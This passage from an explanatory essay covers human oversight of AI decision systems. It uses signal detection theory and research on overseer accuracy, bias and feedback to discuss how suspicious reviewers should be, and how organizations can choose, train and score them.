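In the example, *k* is 49. The trusting reviewer's threshold is ideal if a missed error is as bad as about 7.5 needless reviews, and the skeptic's is ideal if it is as bad as 49. So neither reviewer can be called biased until someone has specified how bad a missed error is relative to a needless review. The formula also shows that a good reviewer can become too suspicious by keeping the same threshold when the AI improves. If a new version makes only 5 errors in 1,000 outputs, the skeptic's ideal threshold rises from 0.75 to about 1.7.

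### Whether overseers help

The reviewers in the example have some ability, but Green doubts that most real overseers have enough. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies require.

His evidence includes both kinds of mistake. London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were, while American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which mostly made the decisions worse. He mentions the Allegheny County screeners who seemed to work around wrong scores, but treats them as an exception. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) is a little more hopeful, describing the research as mixed and pointing to cases in which operators caught a machine's errors.

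The largest body of evidence comes from experiments on people and AI working together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so most of these people were in much the same position as an overseer.

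The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One research team that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same design, with an AI that was 73% accurate, for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
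| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI. But organizations often bring in an AI because it does the task better than their staff, so the staff who oversee it may be poor at deciding when to overrule it.

However, these experiments mostly measured average performance rather than whether reviewers prevented harm. Both the trusting reviewer and the skeptic are less accurate than someone who approves everything, but either could still be worth employing if the errors they catch are harmful enough. The meta-analysis therefore gives good reason to expect that an overseer will often make a strong AI less accurate, but it doesn't show whether the overseer prevents the worst outcomes.

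The participants may also have had little chance to become good overseers. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical study had 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. With feedback, humans and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12 standard deviations), and without it they did slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

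The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of 0.30, and explanations without feedback with a loss of 0.31. That makes sense if people need to see some explanations turn out wrong before they can learn which ones to believe. But the gain is based on only 24 comparisons, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about the studies with feedback might explain it.

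### Skeptical of the wrong system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers would prevent an AI from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier solved sums or decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well on the sums or repaid a lot of the loan.

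About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favored men and Germans. The researchers told the two groups with AI advice which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still affected their choices. Professionals working alone tended to favor women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians.

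The Commission has summarized this experiment in two different ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasized that they were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not its designers had made it fair. Both summaries are accurate, because the professionals were very skeptical of the AI but no more skeptical of the biased system than of the fair one.

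Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, because most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. In the strict sense, the term also requires that participants knew this. The researchers told participants what the AI predicted and how it weighed each characteristic, but the paper doesn't say whether they told them how accurate it was. In interviews afterwards, participants complained that they had no feedback on whether they or the AI had chosen well. Anyone who ignored the generic AI to avoid discriminating also had a good reason to give up money. Participants doubted the fair AI just as much, and it is harder to find a good reason for that.

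The researchers also conclude that participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own prejudices. That seems right, but their stated preferences influenced their choices about as much when they had no AI. Oversight let existing prejudice back into the decision but doesn't seem to have strengthened it.

The way a system presents its advice can also move a reviewer's threshold without changing her ability. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people in Britain judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no AI, others had recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and one group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to decide that the theme was there. Accuracy and sensitivity (*d*′) did not differ significantly between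 the groups, so an employer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the change. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but their thresholds moved just as much.

Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias". It is less clear whether it was harmful, because people without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and the recommendations moved the others closer to neutral. The puzzles didn't penalize either kind of mistake, so there was no correct threshold to compare them with. Mistakes in cancer screening do have consequences, so an employer who changes the layout of a screening program should check whether reviewers have started letting more through.

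### What suspicion costs

Blanket suspicion of an AI also does harm, and much more if the reviewer can reverse the output instead of just asking for a second look. Suppose the AI in the 1,000-output example gives yes-or-no answers and the reviewer flips every answer she flags. The skeptic would correct 15 errors and create 222 new ones, leaving 227 wrong answers where there had been 20. Even the trusting reviewer would increase the number of wrong answers, to 36. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the formula gives a threshold of about 3.3, at which a reviewer with this much ability would reverse roughly one answer in a thousand. Article 14 provides for overriding the output in any particular case, but most reviewers should be far less ready to override it than to ask a colleague.

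At 15 minutes each, the skeptic's flags would also take about 59 hours to review, and the trusting reviewer's about 7. If the AI is deciding who gets emergency housing, those extra hours delay decisions for people who may have nowhere to sleep.

The colleagues who check the skeptic's flags may also start ignoring them, since only about one in 15 is a real error. If they wrongly dismiss six of every ten real errors she flags, the organization will catch about six errors. The trusting reviewer would have achieved the same result with an eighth of the flags, provided that colleagues still took each of hers seriously.

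More overrides also mean more opportunities for prejudice. Green cites studies in which American judges made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. Instructing such judges to "be skeptical of the algorithm" would give them more room to do this, unless the instruction also specified what to be skeptical about.

### Institutionalised distrust

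Green proposes that governments stop relying on individual overseers. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the decision in writing, including evidence that any human oversight it proposes works, and get public approval. He argues that if officials wouldn't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

That is sensible for a bad algorithm, but it fits less well when a system is good and its rare errors are very harmful. An AI that is right 98% of the time may be the best tool available for reading scans, and a hospital could still want a skeptic to look for the errors in the other 2%. Green's requirement for evidence would also help in this case, since the hospital would have to find out whether its skeptic can recognize those errors.

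Johann Laux, the legal scholar who wrote about automation bias with Ruschemeier, proposes a related approach he calls "institutionalised distrust". He takes the idea from democratic theory. Elections, independent courts and the separation of powers protect against officials who may be incompetent or self-interested, and citizens can trust officials more because of these safeguards. Laux applies the same reasoning to the people who oversee AI, who may lack the skill or have the wrong incentives, like an auditor who hopes the developer will hire him again.

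He derives six principles for designing their roles:

- public justification of the system and its oversight
- limited terms for auditors
- collective decisions
- limits on the power of any one institution
- ways for people to appeal and hold overseers to account
- transparency about how the oversight works

He admits they can conflict. Rotating auditors makes it harder for a developer to capture them, for example, but also gives each one less time to learn how the system works. Although his proposal has "distrust" in its name, it doesn't require any single reviewer to be especially suspicious of the AI, because other people will be checking her work.

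Article 14 contains one such rule, for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Laux doubts that two people are enough for pooling their judgment to help much. Signal detection theory suggests that it can help somewhat if either person can block a match. In the earlier example, two trusting reviewers working independently would together catch about 10 of the 20 errors, with 44 false alarms. A single reviewer of the same ability who lowered her threshold enough to raise as many false alarms would catch only about 8.

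The benefit depends on each of them actually checking. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, worked through a hiring system with two official overseers and found a risk that each would leave the job to the other. The rule also has a large exception for police, border and asylum authorities, who don't have to follow it where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although their mistakes can be among the worst. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. A second officer might have prevented the arrest by comparing the two faces.

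### Choosing, training and scoring reviewers

An organization that wants useful skepticism should look for ability first. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes two kinds of candidate: experts in the subject, who can judge whether an output is right, and people trained in how AI systems fail. It also cites four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. A radiologist who has ten seconds per scan lacks, in practice, access to the relevant information, however good she is.

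Gaube and colleagues break the second condition into three parts. The signs of an error must be available to the reviewer, she must notice them, and she must interpret them correctly. This breakdown helps an organization find out why errors get through. If the system's logs reach her a week late, more training won't help. People are also poor at watching for rare events over long periods, so shorter shifts might help more than another warning about automation bias.

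The last row of the earlier table shows how much more an organization can gain from able reviewers than from suspicious ones. The more able reviewer catches 17 errors with 65 false alarms, so she catches more errors than the skeptic and raises fewer false alarms. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that feedback is a promising way to develop such reviewers, but it has to cover some of the outputs they accepted. A reviewer who gets feedback only on the outputs she flagged never learns which errors she missed, and will probably become more trusting whether or not she should.

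Scoring reviewers is harder, because somebody has to know which outputs were really wrong. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, defines effective oversight by its "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can suffer if productivity targets reward staff for accepting the AI's output quickly. An employer could instead score each reviewer on an estimate of her ability:

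*d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, *F* is the share of correct outputs she flags, and *Z* is the inverse of Φ, which turns a share back into a position on the bell curve. The trusting reviewer catches 31% of errors and flags 2.3% of correct outputs, which gives −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5. The skeptic catches 77% and flags 23%, which gives 0.75 − (−0.75) = 1.5. They have the same score even though their agreement rates differ by 21 percentage points.

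*F* is easy to estimate from the second looks, but *H* is difficult because missed errors stay hidden. An auditor who rechecked 100 of the outputs that the trusting reviewer had accepted would expect to find only one or two errors. It would be easier to plant known errors among the real outputs and remove any the reviewer misses before they affect anyone. With 25 planted errors, the trusting reviewer would catch about 8 and the skeptic about 19. The margin of error on *d*′ would be about half a point, which is small enough to distinguish either of them from the more able reviewer but too large to rank people who are nearly equal. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, or reviewers would learn to spot the planted ones.

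The organization should set the threshold for flagging, since it can estimate the consequences of a missed error and a reviewer usually can't. It could tell reviewers to flag more when lives are at stake and less when there is a backlog of second reviews. A reviewer who flags more than that has misjudged the threshold, and her manager can ask her to flag less without accusing her of bias against machines.

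Someone has to decide what counts as an error before anyone can do these calculations. Langer and colleagues point out that reviewers looking for unfair outputs need a standard of fairness. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, for example, the generic hiring AI was 91% accurate and the fair one 85%, because gender and nationality helped to predict how applicants had performed. If an employer counted only wrong predictions as errors, a recruiter who objected to the generic AI's preference for men would usually lower her score.
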